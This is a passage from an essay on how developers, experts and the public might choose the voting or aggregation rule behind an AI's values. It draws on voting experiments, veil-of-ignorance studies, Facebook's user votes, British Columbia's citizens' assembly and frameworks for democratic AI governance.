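In one version, 45 people had stakes between −€7 and €7, with gains and losses equally likely. Judged in advance, majority rule was best for the group, but about three quarters of the proposals from people with something at stake were for the threshold that best served the proposer. Larger stakes made people more selfish. Those who stood to lose €1 or more proposed a threshold other than the one that served them best 15% of the time, compared with 39% for those who stood to lose 50 cents or less. For people who stood to gain those amounts, the figures were 19% and 33%. Most proposals were self-serving even when ten cents was at stake.

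In another version, each of 55 people had a one-in-five chance of gaining €14 and otherwise lost €1. One supporter should be enough, because a gain of €14 outweighs four losses of €1. Of the people who stood to gain, 88% proposed this rule, which was also in their own interest. Of those who stood to lose, 56% proposed unanimity, which let them avoid losing €1 even if all the others stood to gain €14. But 19% proposed that one vote should be enough, against their own interest.

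Groups that chose their threshold earned about €0.47 more per person in each round than groups with a fixed majority rule. The difference was far from statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that letting people choose the rule made them better off. People behaved less selfishly when proposing rules than when voting on outcomes, which is more encouraging for a meta-vote. In the first version, about 25% of proposed thresholds went against narrow self-interest, compared with only 4% of votes. Engelmann and Grüner suggest that choosing a rule may make people feel they should do the right thing, and that some people who had proposed a generous rule then felt free to vote selfishly.

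Grüner and colleagues asked 130 participants to propose voting rules without knowing what they would personally gain or lose. Participants knew the possible gains and losses and how likely each was. They each proposed a threshold, the number of votes required, for 21 situations. On average, they correctly asked for more votes when the potential losses were larger than the gains, but only 34% of proposals matched the best threshold. If people then voted in their own interest, the proposed rules would produce 63% of the benefit available under the best rules, compared with about 59% if majority rule applied every time.

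Participants behind the veil had no conflict of interest, but they still made mistakes. In 16% of proposals, they protected the wrong side, for instance by making a change harder when its supporters had more at stake. These proposals caused 59% of the lost benefit. Participants also raised the threshold when losses became more likely, although the best threshold depends only on the size of the gains and losses. When everybody stood to gain or lose €2.50, the best threshold was always three, but the average proposal rose from 2.4 when the chance of a loss was one third to 3.7 when it was two thirds. Voters choosing a rule for AI could easily make the same error by demanding a higher threshold because they expect many people to dislike a change, even though those people can already vote against it.

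A veil also doesn't help if people can reject the rule once they learn how it affects them. In *Flip a coin or vote*, Hoffmann and Renes found that groups often couldn't use more efficient methods because participants had to accept the method first. Participants' willingness to accept a method seemed to depend more on the payoffs it had produced than on its theoretical merits.

### Choosing an AI's principles behind a veil

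Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) applied the veil to AI in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*. The team, mostly at Google's AI company DeepMind, recruited 2,508 people for five online studies. Each participant joined a group of four whose members harvested trees from separate fields, some much denser than others. The participant chose a principle for an AI assistant, which would either collect as many trees as possible by helping in the dense fields or help the worst-off players. Half of the participants chose before learning which field was theirs, and the rest already knew.

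The table gives the veil's effect as an odds ratio. A ratio of 2 means the veil doubled the odds of choosing to help the worst-off.

| Study | Recruited | Design | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic game | 9.3 |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat of the basic game | 2.6 |
| 3 | 891 | Real-time game with avatars | 2.2 |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the other players were bots | 4.5 |
| 5 | 235 | Bar charts with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" | No significant effect |

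The first estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 to 37.6, so the two large studies are a better guide to the size of the effect. DeepMind's own account, *How can we build human values into AI?* (Gabriel and McKee, 2023), describes the pattern as consistent across all five versions, but the difference between the two conditions was not statistically significant in the fifth.

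Weidinger and colleagues think that people may need a description in words to prompt them to think about fairness. If the organizers of a meta-vote replace an AI's answers with letters to hide the topic, they should therefore still explain in plain language what each rule does. Otherwise, voters may have nothing to prompt them to think about principles.

Choosing behind the veil also made people more willing to keep helping the worst-off. After the game, the researchers assigned people to a new field and asked which principle they would choose now. In the second study, among people who had chosen to help the worst-off but would have earned more by switching, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 30% of those who had known their position. The veil made no such difference for people who had chosen to maximize the harvest. About 30% of them kept their choice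 in either condition, so the veil did not make people more likely to keep their choice whatever it was.

Participants' explanations suggest that fairness motivated their choices behind the veil. In the first study, whether people mentioned fairness accounted for 51% of the variation in those choices, while attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5% and political orientation for less than 3%. But people wrote their explanations after choosing, so some may have used fairness to justify a choice they had made for other reasons.

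The experiment is less like a real meta-vote than its title suggests, because participants chose between two principles for distributing trees, both written by the researchers. In earlier experiments by Frohlich and colleagues, people behind a veil often preferred a mixed principle that guarantees everybody a minimum and then maximizes the total. DeepMind did not offer that option. A developer that used a veil but wrote the options itself would keep much of the influence that the veil is supposed to remove.

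The wider evidence is mixed. *Doing the right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation* (2024) cites seven studies in which people made more generous choices before they knew their roles, but notes that others found mixed effects or none. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) repeated one of the older human experiments on principles of justice with AI agents in place of people. The agents' judgments could differ from people's, and depended on the model and language the researchers used. A developer that put AI agents behind a veil to choose a fair rule could therefore influence the result by choosing the model, even though the agents have no field of their own to protect.

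### Extrapolating what people would want

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a more radical way to deal with self-interest. A very advanced AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and thought better, and act on the wishes they then shared. One of his aims was to give people alive today no motive to fight over the AI's starting procedure. Nobody would gain by building the AI first if it extrapolated everybody's values in the same way regardless of who built it.

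Baum's argument that somebody has to make the first choices applies here too. Extrapolation is one way to measure people's values, and designers could instead use the values people hold now. They also have to decide whose values to extrapolate and what to do where the results conflict. Baum quotes Yudkowsky as allowing for a later switch to ordinary voting "when people are grown enough to handle it", and somebody would have to decide when that was.

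The motive to fight can also return. Baum imagines one country that invests in AI and another that invests in weapons. The first builds an AI that follows the combined values of everybody alive. The second then kills the first country's population, and the AI follows the values of the survivors. Designers could remove this incentive by counting everybody who was alive on an earlier date, but they would have to choose the date, and countries with different rates of population growth would prefer different dates.

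An attack would be pointless if extrapolation led everybody to the same values, as a defender of Yudkowsky could answer, but this would deter potential attackers only if they believed beforehand that it would. If a religious movement expects the AI to extrapolate its members out of their faith, telling them that the procedure treats everybody alike will not reassure them.

### When people already know their views

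The participants in the harvesting game learned which field was theirs during the experiment, so the experimenters could easily withhold that information. But people arrive at a meta-vote already knowing what they think about abortion, erotica or political persuasion. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* notes that Rawls's veil would hide people's psychological dispositions as well as their wealth, race and education, which no organizer can do. Asking voters to imagine that they hold different opinions may help a little, but they will still know their own when they vote.

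Organizers can more easily keep people uncertain about which questions the rule will decide. A rule that will cover thousands of unknown requests over several years is harder to exploit than one for a single essay. Engelmann and Grüner point out that this approach has limits, because new problems sometimes need their own rules, and people often know what they want by the time those problems appear. A company that discovers an unexpected use of its chatbot may face this situation.

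Uncertainty about the questions also does little to help people who expect to lose on all of them. Suppose four of five voters always agree with one another and the fifth always disagrees with them. The fifth knows before seeing any proposals that she will never get her way under majority rule. If changes need unanimity, none will pass. Each side will then get its way half the time, provided the four are as likely to favor a change as to oppose it. She will therefore want unanimity, and the four will want majority rule. If all five voters' views were instead unrelated to one another, they would be in the position that Rae described and would all want majority rule.

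Whether people can choose a rule without knowing if it will hurt them depends largely on whether the same people keep losing. OpenAI's survey found disagreement about political content, sexual content and conspiracy theories. If people in the minority on one of these topics are often in the majority on another, they have reason to want a fair rule. If one group loses on all three, its members already know which rules would hurt them. Organizers could check this before a vote on the rule by applying each rule to existing survey data and counting how often each participant loses.

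A partial veil is probably still useful. In Engelmann and Grüner's first experiment, people proposed self-serving rules less often when they had less to gain. Uncertainty about future questions reduces what most voters can expect to gain from a biased rule, even though they still know their own opinions. It will have the least effect on people whose views on different topics are correlated and who can predict whether most others will agree with them.

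## Whether a vote on the rule makes it legitimate

Someone who expects to be in the minority on every topic can vote for a rule that protects her, lose, and then lose every later decision under the rule that won. Supporters of voting on the rule will tell her that it is legitimate because the public chose it. They need an argument if they mean that she ought to accept the rule, and a survey or an experiment if they mean that people in her position generally do accept it.

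An institution's right to decide is separate from whether people accept its decisions. If a company holds a vote that it plans to ignore, and its users trust the chatbot more as a result, acceptance has risen but the company has no more right to decide than before. Conversely, a court can have the right to make a ruling that most people hate.

### What endorsement adds to good reasons

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, doubts that developers could settle which principles an AI should follow by finding the true moral theory. Even if they found it, evidence and reason alone would not convince everyone, and building it into powerful AI would impose it on those who remained unconvinced. Gabriel therefore looks for a fair way to choose principles despite continuing disagreement, and voting is one option.

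Gabriel's argument for voting depends on the difference between justifying a principle and endorsing it. A principle is justified if good reasons support it, even if no one has agreed to live under it. A vote can also show that people have actively endorsed the principle, which Gabriel thinks makes it binding in a way it would not otherwise be. Gabriel adds that less powerful forms of AI may not need this endorsement, but that systems making decisions on a national or international scale may.

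Gabriel's argument is about votes on an AI's principles. It is stronger in one way when applied to aggregation rules, because people who will never agree about the abortion essay might still agree on how to settle their disagreement. But it is also weaker, because they would be endorsing a rule whose results they can barely foresee.

A vote also needs an electorate, a forum and a voting method, and Gabriel concedes that choosing them could start a regress. He suggests comparing proposals in public discussion and building support for those that hold up best, without expecting to find a perfect system. If that is right, legitimacy comes in degrees, and a vote on the rule could give it more authority than it would have without a vote, even if the method of counting is debatable.

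### Doing without a vote

Many people accept decisions by judges and central bankers they never voted for. One explanation is that these officials get good results. The 2025 paper *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* argues that anyone who defends democracy by its results must show that people would be better off with a say in how an AI behaves, and that experts could not deliver the same benefits in another way.

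A vote on the rule might fail that test. When 130 people proposed voting thresholds without knowing their own stakes, their proposals would have produced 63% of the available benefit. An economist with the right formula could have produced all of it. But the experimenters measured benefit as total money, and a group that cared more about its worst-off members could reasonably have rejected the economist's thresholds.

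*Position* (2026), a paper on aligning AI with people's aspirations, distinguishes the legitimacy of a process from the quality of the norms it produces, and notes that majorities have often endorsed discriminatory norms. This distinction counts against relying on a vote alone, because voting for a bad rule does not make it good, and equally against relying on results alone, because someone with no right to impose a rule may still impose a good one.

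A developer that appeals to good results should also show them for each group, since averages can hide failures. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* gives a hypothetical example with two equally large groups. In one, 80% of people prefer answer A, and in the other, 20% do. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences still matches the overall figure of 50%.

Publishing the reasons for a rule may also help make it legitimate. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that a written list of principles lets the public understand and debate an AI's values, which is much harder when those values come from the opaque choices of crowdworkers. The same applies to aggregation rules. If a company says it uses the Borda count because last places should count against a response, critics can dispute that reason. They have much less to dispute if the company trains a reward model and never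 mentions that the result resembles a Borda count.

Gabriel discusses two approaches that could supply such reasons without a vote. One is the veil of ignorance, and the other looks for principles that people with different religions and philosophies can all support for their own reasons. Human rights are the main candidate for such principles. But Gabriel also describes how easily a claim of universal agreement can be mistaken. A review of 84 AI ethics documents found that they converged on values such as fairness and privacy but disagreed about what these meant in practice. Companies had written the largest share of the documents, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America had little part in them.

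People may also accept a decision because they can contest it. That right means little unless someone independent of the developer hears the complaint and can order a change. A person who thinks a rule mistreats her group could then ask to see the results under other rules and get a reasoned answer. In one respect this gives a minority more than a vote does, because one person with a good argument can win an appeal but cannot outvote a majority.

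These alternatives work best for ruling out bad rules. If every reasonable person can see what is wrong with a rule that reverses unanimous preferences, a developer hardly needs a vote to drop it. A vote adds most when more than one rule is defensible. Borda and a Condorcet rule, for example, can both have good reasons behind them, produce decent results and survive an appeal. Somebody then has to choose between them, and people who had no say can fairly ask why they were not the ones to choose.

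### Losing both votes

The benefit of a vote on the rule is less clear for a permanent minority. Suppose again that four of five voters always agree with one another and the fifth always disagrees. She wants changes to require unanimity but loses the vote on the rule 4–1, and then loses each later decision 4–1 under majority rule.

Gabriel mentions three common reasons for valuing votes: they may lead to better decisions, they let more people live under rules they have endorsed, and they treat people as equals. Better decisions help the fifth voter only if the other four judge her interests correctly. The second reason doesn't apply to her, because only the other four endorsed the rules. Equality does apply, because her ballot counted as much as anyone else's, and giving it more weight would have given the others less. She would have a complaint against a developer who never asked her, and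 she doesn't have that complaint against the other four voters, even though her vote never changed a result and never could have.

Most people who lose a vote have another reason to accept the result, since they may win the next one. The fifth voter never will, so she doesn't have this reason to accept majority rule.

The fifth voter might get more from a guarantee that the majority can't remove. Reducing the number of decisions that bind everyone could also help. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* describes systems that follow a particular perspective when someone specifies it. If a chatbot did this for the essay request, she and the other voters could each have the essay written their own way. That would not work for something like mass political persuasion, where the answer one user gets affects many other people.

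The fifth voter may therefore have more reason to accept a rule that protects her, even if a developer imposes it, than a harsher rule adopted by a vote she was sure to lose. The other four could object that nobody asked them. The same rule can be more legitimate toward some people than toward others, and a majority vote is least convincing to the people who most need a reason to accept the result.

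### Whether voting changes how people behave

There is some evidence that people respect rules more when they helped choose them. Farmers break irrigation rules less often when they wrote the rules themselves, and Swiss cantons with more democratic participation have less tax evasion. But communities that make their own rules may have been more cooperative to begin with.

Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, designed an experiment to separate these explanations. They put 276 students at Brown University into groups of four and had them play a prisoner's dilemma in changing pairs. Each player earned 50 points if both cooperated and 40 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 60 and the cooperator earned 10. Defecting therefore paid better whatever the other player did.

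After ten rounds, each group voted on a fine that would cut the lone defector's earnings from 60 points to 48. With the fine, a player earned more by cooperating than by defecting, as long as the other player cooperated too. A computer then decided at random whether to count the group's votes. If the votes didn't count, the computer chose at random whether to impose the fine. Participants learned whether the fine applied and whether their votes had decided it, then played ten more rounds.

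This design let Dal Bó and colleagues compare people who had voted the same way and faced the same payoffs. The table gives the share who cooperated in the first round after the vote, with the number of people in brackets.

| Participant's vote | Fine in force? | Group's votes decided | Computer decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the fine | Yes | 82% (55) | 58% (33) |
| Against the fine | Yes | 41% (17) | 42% (31) |
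| For the fine | No | 24% (25) | 24% (34) |
| Against the fine | No | 15% (55) | 4% (26) |

Supporters of the fine cooperated far more when their group had chosen it. Dal Bó and colleagues calculate that choosing the fine democratically made its effect on cooperation about 40% larger. They also checked whether people had cooperated more simply because they learned from the result that others supported the fine, and found that this did not explain the difference.

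People who did not get what they voted for are more relevant to a disputed rule. Opponents who had to play with the fine cooperated equally often whether their group or the computer had imposed it. The same was true of supporters who had to play without it. Voting strengthened the commitment of people who won but seems to have had no effect, at least at first, on those who lost. The comparison for opponents includes only 17 people who had lost a vote, so it could have missed a fairly large effect.

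Later in the game, opponents of a fine did cooperate more when their group had chosen it. The difference was around 30 percentage points from the third to the sixth round after the vote, and then faded. Dal Bó and colleagues attribute the difference partly to opponents meeting supporters who were cooperating. People who lose a vote may start cooperating because the winners do, without thinking any better of the vote.

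The effect does not appear everywhere. In *The Democracy Effect*, Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei found it again when they reanalyzed the 2010 data with a different method, but not in a new experiment in which people worked at a task and their pay did not depend on anyone else's effort. Using a chatbot is probably closer to the new experiment, since most people get a useful answer whether or not other users accept the rule behind it. Acceptance would matter more if a developer needed people to rank answers honestly in later rounds, because that takes some cooperation.

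In the 2010 experiment, the alternative to a vote was a computer that had visibly ignored the participants' votes. A company or an expert panel that gives its reasons might do better than that. If holding a vote makes its supporters more cooperative, a developer may also want to appear to hold one even if it doesn't intend to give up control.

### Which methods people accept

People also judge the method of voting. In an online experiment in Zurich in July 2021, 120 people from 22 countries answered the same questions with four kinds of ballot: choosing one option, marking each option as approved, neutral or disapproved, scoring each option from 0 to 4, and ranking options for a modified Borda count. They then rated each method from 0 to 4 on whether they would comply with the result and accept it as fair.

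On questions about COVID-19 policy, including vaccines and lockdowns, the median rating was 1 for choosing a single option and 3 for each of the other methods. When people voted on their favorite colors, the median was 3 for all four methods. Participants seem to have cared more about expressing themselves fully when the subject was serious and divisive. Those who ranked the same option first on every ballot liked the detailed methods best. Less consistent participants saw less advantage in them, perhaps because ranking five options is tiring when you aren't sure what you think.

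All participants used the ballots in the same order, from simplest to most complex, which may have affected their ratings. The experiment also varied how people recorded their opinions but did not test different ways of counting them. Its results therefore give a developer a reason to collect rankings or scores on contested questions, but they don't help the developer choose between Borda and a Condorcet rule once people have ranked the answers.

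City budgets provide some evidence about methods for counting votes. Aarau, in Switzerland, let residents divide public money among projects using the method of equal shares, which aims to represent preferences in proportion to how many voters hold them. More projects won funding from the same budget, and residents preferred proportional methods. Other research on municipal budgeting found that people considered equal shares fairer than the traditional method, but that a fair process could not fully make up for a disappointing outcome.

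*AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) studied how to win the consent of people on the losing side. Some participants could neither express their views nor see how the result was reached, and they described the process as hollow. Others trusted a process because they could see how people had voted, and one wanted a sentence or two explaining why a proposal had failed. Another openly said that winning mattered: "when it passed, great; when it fails, I question legitimacy".

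None of these experiments compared an AI whose rule the public chose with one whose rule experts or a company chose. They make it plausible that people would accept a visible, expressive process more readily than a hidden one, but they give less reason to expect that losers would accept a rule just because it was put to a vote.

### Facebook's user votes

Facebook gave its users a vote on its policies from 2009 to 2012. Users had protested when the company changed its terms in a way that appeared to let it use their information indefinitely after they left. In February 2009, Facebook (2009) promised to let users comment on proposed policies and sometimes vote on them. A vote would be binding if more than 30% of active users took part. The company would still decide the timing and release of products.

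After the first vote, Facebook would put a new proposal to a vote only if it drew more than 7,000 comments, according to a clause quoted in openDemocracy's *E pluribus Facebook*. Facebook put three proposals to a vote.

| Vote | Users | Votes cast | Result | Votes needed to bind | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | About 200 million | Over 600,000 | About 74% for the new policies | 60 million | Adopted the new policies |
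| June 2012 | Over 900 million | 342,632 | 87% for keeping the old policies | Over 270 million | Adopted the new policies |
| December 2012 | About 1.06 billion | 668,872 | 88% for keeping the old policies | About 318 million | Adopted the new policies and ended the votes |

Turnout in Facebook's 2009 vote was 0.32%, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009). That was below the 30% needed to make the result binding, but Facebook accepted the result anyway and said it would consider lowering the threshold, as ABC News reported in *Facebook To Adopt New Governing Documents*. The threshold was still 30% in June 2012, when turnout fell to about 0.04%. In that vote, 297,883 people chose to keep the existing policies, but Facebook said it would replace them, according to the company announcement reproduced in the Benton Institute's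 *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote*.

Elliot Schrage, a Facebook vice president, had already said that the company would review the process. In his June post, *The Facebook Site Governance Vote* (2012), he argued that regulators now held Facebook to account in ways they had not in 2009, through privacy audits in the United States and Ireland and supervision of its shares. In November, in *Proposed Updates to our Governing Documents* (2012), he proposed ending the votes because the comment requirement had encouraged "the quantity of comments over their quality".

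The last vote, in December, drew the most voters. Schrage (2012), in *Our Site Governance Vote*, reported that 589,141 of the 668,872 voters (88%) wanted to keep the existing documents. Turnout was about 0.06%, so the result was only advisory, and the company went ahead with the changes. The vote covered a package that included ending users' right to vote, along with changes to messaging and to the use of data from Instagram. Some of those who opposed the package may therefore not have minded losing the right to vote.

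In *A Democracy called Facebook?*, Engelmann, Grossklags and Papakyriakopoulos examined 5,269 comments from around the time of the last vote. Many people complained that they had not heard about the vote in time, and some had found Facebook's email in a spam folder. Voters had to use a separate app, and Facebook had shortened the comment period for some proposals from 30 days to seven or 14. Schrage wrote that the company had made substantial efforts to inform people by email and in their news feeds. But Engelmann and colleagues point out that messages on the site had raised turnout in the 2010 congressional elections, in an experiment on 61 million users, and that Facebook did not use similar methods for its own votes.

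Facebook had a reasonable case for disregarding the result of an open online poll. Some 589,000 self-selected voters cannot represent a billion users, especially when activists had organized some of the opposition. But the company could have met this objection by inviting a random sample of users to vote, and instead it ended the votes altogether.

When a turnout requirement is too high to meet, the side that wins by default wins every vote. The threshold favored Facebook because low turnout left the company free to adopt its own proposal. If low turnout had kept the old policies in force, Facebook would have had a strong reason to bring out voters or lower the threshold. It might also have been unable to change any policy, since 30% of a billion people would probably never vote on a privacy document.

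Facebook shortened some comment periods despite its earlier announcement, but it kept to its published terms on when a vote would bind it. Those terms allowed it to override the people who voted. Bachmann and colleagues argue that collective control depends on who takes part at which stages, which decisions are open to them and how their input affects the outcome. Facebook decided all three. The terms became more lopsided as its user base grew, because 7,000 comments became easier to collect while 30% of users became a larger number. A developer could hold a meta-vote on the same terms, lose it by a wide margin, and keep its preferred rule without breaking a promise.

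### What each chooser would need

A developer has the best claim to choose the rule when little is at stake and people can easily use something else. For a writing assistant, it may be enough to publish the rule and the reasons for it before collecting answers, and to send complaints to an independent reviewer who can order changes. The case for this approach is much weaker for a system that screens job applicants, because they cannot go elsewhere. Consulting the public adds some legitimacy if the developer has committed to act on the result. If the developer has kept the right to ignore the result, it should present the decision as its own.

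Experts need authority from somebody else to choose the rule. A panel that a developer hires has no more right to choose it than the developer. A panel that an elected legislature appoints has a better claim, provided its members explain the values behind their advice, disclose what they stand to gain, and can lose their positions. Experts who say their rule will produce better results should measure those results by a standard that the affected people accept.

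A public vote can confer legitimacy only if the voters resemble the affected population and the developer cannot change the terms or set the result aside. People who can expect to lose every time also need protections that the majority cannot vote away. Without these protections, they have less reason than the winners to accept the rule.

The public's endorsement also weakens with time. A sample that votes in 2026 cannot endorse a rule for people who first encounter the system in 2030, and some of the voters will have changed their minds after seeing what the rule does. Repeating the vote every few years would give both groups a say. New Zealand voted again in 2011 on the electoral system it had adopted in 1993.

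## Dividing the decision among developer, experts and public

Developers, experts and the public each lack something they would need to choose the rule alone, so perhaps none of them should make the whole decision. That decision involves at least five tasks: excluding unacceptable rules, explaining the consequences of the rest, choosing one, carrying it out, and revising it later.

Dividing these tasks uses each party's skills and makes the choice harder to rig. An expert who helps write the menu may favor her own method, but other people decide whether to pick it. The developer has to apply a rule it didn't choose, so it can't select one that gives the answer it wants. Voters who would back a terrible rule for selfish reasons won't find it on the menu. To tilt the result, one party would usually need help from another with different interests.

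### Who should do what

Experts are best placed to exclude rules that almost anyone would object to, such as those that can reverse a unanimous preference, and they should exclude only those. Reasonable people differ on whether a rule should give a 40% minority some share of the decisions, so experts should keep both kinds of rule as options. Narrowing the options also has a theoretical benefit, since Koray and Slinko showed that excluding inefficient rules lets some rules other than dictatorships select themselves when used to choose among rules.

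The developer should be able to remove rules it can't implement, but only if outside engineers confirm the problem. Bachmann and colleagues warn that developers choosing a model's design can easily cite technical requirements as a reason to disregard public opinion altogether.

Experts who disagree with one another need to explain the remaining rules, so that nobody hears only one side. The developer can help by supplying rankings from earlier surveys, which show how often the rules conflict and who loses under each.

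The affected people should then choose the rule, because the remaining differences are mostly about values. The developer has to apply it, since nobody else can train its models, but outsiders can check its work if it publishes the rankings.

The last task, revision, is the easiest to neglect. People who like the current rule gain from delaying its review, so neither the developer nor the winners of the last vote should control the date of the next one.

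### British Columbia's citizens' assembly

The Canadian province of British Columbia once divided the choice of a voting rule in a similar way. Under its first-past-the-post system, the party with the most votes lost the 1996 election, and in 2001 the opposition won 42% of the vote but only two of the legislature's 79 seats. The Liberals, who won in 2001, had promised that an assembly of randomly selected citizens would review the system and that any change it recommended would go to a referendum. The government hired Gordon Gibson to work out the details. By Gibson's account, it largely adopted his plan but doubled the size of the citizens' assembly.

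*Making Every Vote Count* (2004), by the British Columbia Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform, describes how the assembly's members were chosen. Organizers sent 23,034 letters to randomly chosen voters, and 1,715 people, about 7%, responded positively. Of these, 964 attended selection meetings, where staff drew names from a hat to pick one man and one woman from each district. When the draw produced no Indigenous members, the organizers added two, bringing the total to 161, including the chair. The members were therefore drawn at random from people willing to give up much of a year, who may have differed from everybody else.

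Two political scientists designed a course on voting systems, which the members attended over six weekends in early 2004. The members then held 50 public hearings and received 1,603 written submissions. In the fall they settled on three values: proportional results, local representation and a wide choice for voters. They designed two systems in detail to fit these values. One was mixed-member proportional (MMP), the system New Zealand had adopted. The other was the single transferable vote (STV), in which voters rank candidates for several seats, and votes pass to the voter's next choice when a candidate doesn't need them or can't use them.

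The members preferred STV to MMP by 123 votes to 31. They then voted 142–11 against keeping first-past-the-post and 146–7 to recommend STV. They also wanted citizens to help review the new system after three elections.

The legislature had set the conditions for the referendum. The table shows that vote and the two that followed.

| Year | Support for change | Support needed | Districts with a majority for change | Districts needed |
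|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 57.69% | 60% | 77 of 79 | 48 |
| 2009 | 39.09% | 60% | 8 of 85 | 51 |
| 2018 | 38.70% | More than 50% | – | – |

Elections BC's *Chief Electoral Officer Announces Results of the Referendum on Electoral Reform* (2005) confirmed that the proposal had easily passed the district test but had won 57.69% of the vote, 2.31 percentage points short of the required 60%. Support for change was higher than the 53.9% New Zealand had when it switched, but British Columbia kept its old rule because of the 60% threshold. First-past-the-post needed only a little over 40% to stay in place, and it got 42.31%.

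People disagreed about whether this was fair. Hon (2005), writing the day after the vote, thought a high threshold was arguably reasonable for such a large change, but noted that an earlier provincial referendum, on treaties with Indigenous peoples, had needed only a simple majority. An October 2005 article in Policy Options called the double threshold too high. Craig Henschel, a member of the assembly, called it "an attempt to stop the reform from happening" in testimony published by openparliament.ca.

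Henschel was giving his opinion of the government's motives. The legislature had approved the referendum conditions unanimously, but voters had elected 77 Liberals and only two members of any other party, so the vote is weak evidence that the conditions had broad support.

After the near miss, the government held a second vote. According to Elections BC's *Statement of Votes* (2010), the government said that voters had not known what the new electoral districts would look like. For the second vote, it had maps drawn up for both systems and gave each side's campaign $500,000. Support was more than 18 points lower than in the first vote.

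The 60% threshold may have protected the province from a shallow majority, as a defender could argue, but the question also changed between the two votes. The 2005 ballot asked voters to accept or reject the assembly's recommendation, while the 2009 ballot listed the old and new systems side by side. The province had also not used STV in between, so we can't tell from the result whether voters would have kept it after trying it, as New Zealanders kept MMP.

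British Columbia held its 2018 referendum without a new citizens' assembly. Instead, the Attorney General of British Columbia's *How We Vote* (2018) made recommendations on every aspect of the vote. Change now needed only 50% plus one (BIV 2018), but 61.3% preferred first-past-the-post. A second question asked voters to rank three proportional systems. Mixed-member proportional (MMP) won after one round of transfers, but about 40% of ballots had no valid answer to this question (Elections BC 2018).

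In November 2025, *Toward a Stronger Democracy in BC* (Special Committee on Democratic and Electoral Reform, 2025) recommended that the government consider a new assembly, with a panel of experts to advise it. Premier David Eby rejected the idea a month later. In *David Eby on an 'Eventful' and Troubled Year*, MacLeod (2025) quotes him as having "absolutely no appetite" for another referendum either. Citizens had studied the electoral systems, recommended one and voted on it, but they couldn't set the threshold for passing it or start another round.

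### Who controls the process

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) proposes the Democracy Levels framework for describing how much power an organization has given up. The framework is modeled on the levels of automation for self-driving cars. At each level, a democratic process takes over another part of a decision from the "unilateral authority", such as an AI company.

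| Level | What the democratic process does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing: the company decides alone |
| 1 | Informs the company, which interprets the result as it likes |
| 2 | Produces a complete decision that takes effect unless the company amends or vetoes it by a method fixed in advance |
| 3 | Makes a decision that the company can't veto, provided it is feasible |
| 4 | Starts automatically under conditions fixed in advance, and binds the company |
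| 5 | Also decides when and how such processes will run |

Suppose the decision is how far an AI may go to persuade people. At level 1, the public makes recommendations and the company writes the rules. At level 3, the public writes the rules. At level 4, a plan to deploy a new model could trigger a new round of public input without anyone at the company having to start it.

Ovadya and colleagues place Anthropic's experiment with a public constitution at about level 1. It could have reached level 2 if Anthropic had decided beforehand how it would edit and reject principles, and level 3 if it had promised to adopt the result. They place Meta's Oversight Board, an outside body that rules on disputed posts, at level 4 for individual posts but level 1 for its advice on wider policy.

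A high level doesn't guarantee a good process. For instance, the Oversight Board's members were never meant to represent the public. Ovadya and colleagues therefore separately assess whether participants are representative and well informed, whether the company can bind itself to the result, and whether the public trusts the process. They warn that giving power to a poor process can commit an organization to a bad decision.

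Level 5, called metagovernance, matters most for choosing an aggregation rule. Formally, Facebook's user votes came close to level 4, but Facebook controlled the terms and could end the votes. British Columbia's 2005 referendum fits level 3, because a result above both thresholds would have bound the government. The legislature had kept the power to set those thresholds, which turned out to be decisive.

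The framework lets a company use different levels for different decisions, and few organizations would want to put every decision at level 5. Ovadya and colleagues think the moral case for giving up power is stronger when a decision affects third parties, those people can't easily opt out, and the effects are large enough to make doing so worthwhile.

### Public input before the final answers

A company could give up all control over the aggregation rule and still make most of the decisions that shape its AI. In their May 2026 proposal for "collective control" of AI, Bachmann and colleagues therefore look for places to take public input throughout development.

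| Stage | What people could decide |
|---|---|
| Approving the use | Whether to build the system, and what standards it must meet |
| Collecting data | Which kinds of data to use or exclude |
| Labeling data | Which labels to use, and how to handle annotators who disagree |
| Designing and training the model | How to trade accuracy against energy use or ease of explanation |
| Fine-tuning | Which values and principles the model should follow |
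| Evaluation | Whether the finished system meets the agreed standards |
| Use | Which sources the system consults, and what it does when principles conflict |

Different stages call for different aggregation rules. Bachmann and colleagues suggest setting numerical standards with methods based on the median, which limit the influence of extreme or dishonest answers. Suppose five people propose maximum error rates of 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 10% for a system that screens job applications. The median is 3% and the average is 4.2%. If the last person exaggerates and says 50%, the average rises to 12.2%, but the median stays at 3%.

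One way to divide technical choices is for the developer to restrict the options to designs powerful enough for the job and let the public choose among them. Another is for the public to rule out designs it finds unacceptable and leave the final choice to the developer.

They also propose a test that an outside auditor could run on the finished system. The auditor compares the system's answer to a request with the answer it would give if it ignored everyone's input. If everyone prefers the second answer, something has gone wrong between the consultation and the product. An unfair system can still pass this test, since an answer that is ideal for one person and terrible for the rest can pass.

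Bachmann and colleagues do not propose particular institutions and have not tested the framework on a real system. Asking the public about all seven stages would also take a lot of work, so a developer would have to decide which stages matter most, or let the public decide.

### A scheme for one developer

This hypothetical scheme illustrates how the tasks could fit together. Suppose a developer needs a rule for turning people's rankings into a chatbot's default answers to contested requests.

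1. An independent organizer appoints six experts who favor different rules. They remove a rule only if five of them agree, and they publish their reasons. Say they remove plurality and the runoff, which leaves the Borda count, a Condorcet rule, and a rule that gives minorities a proportional share of decisions over time.
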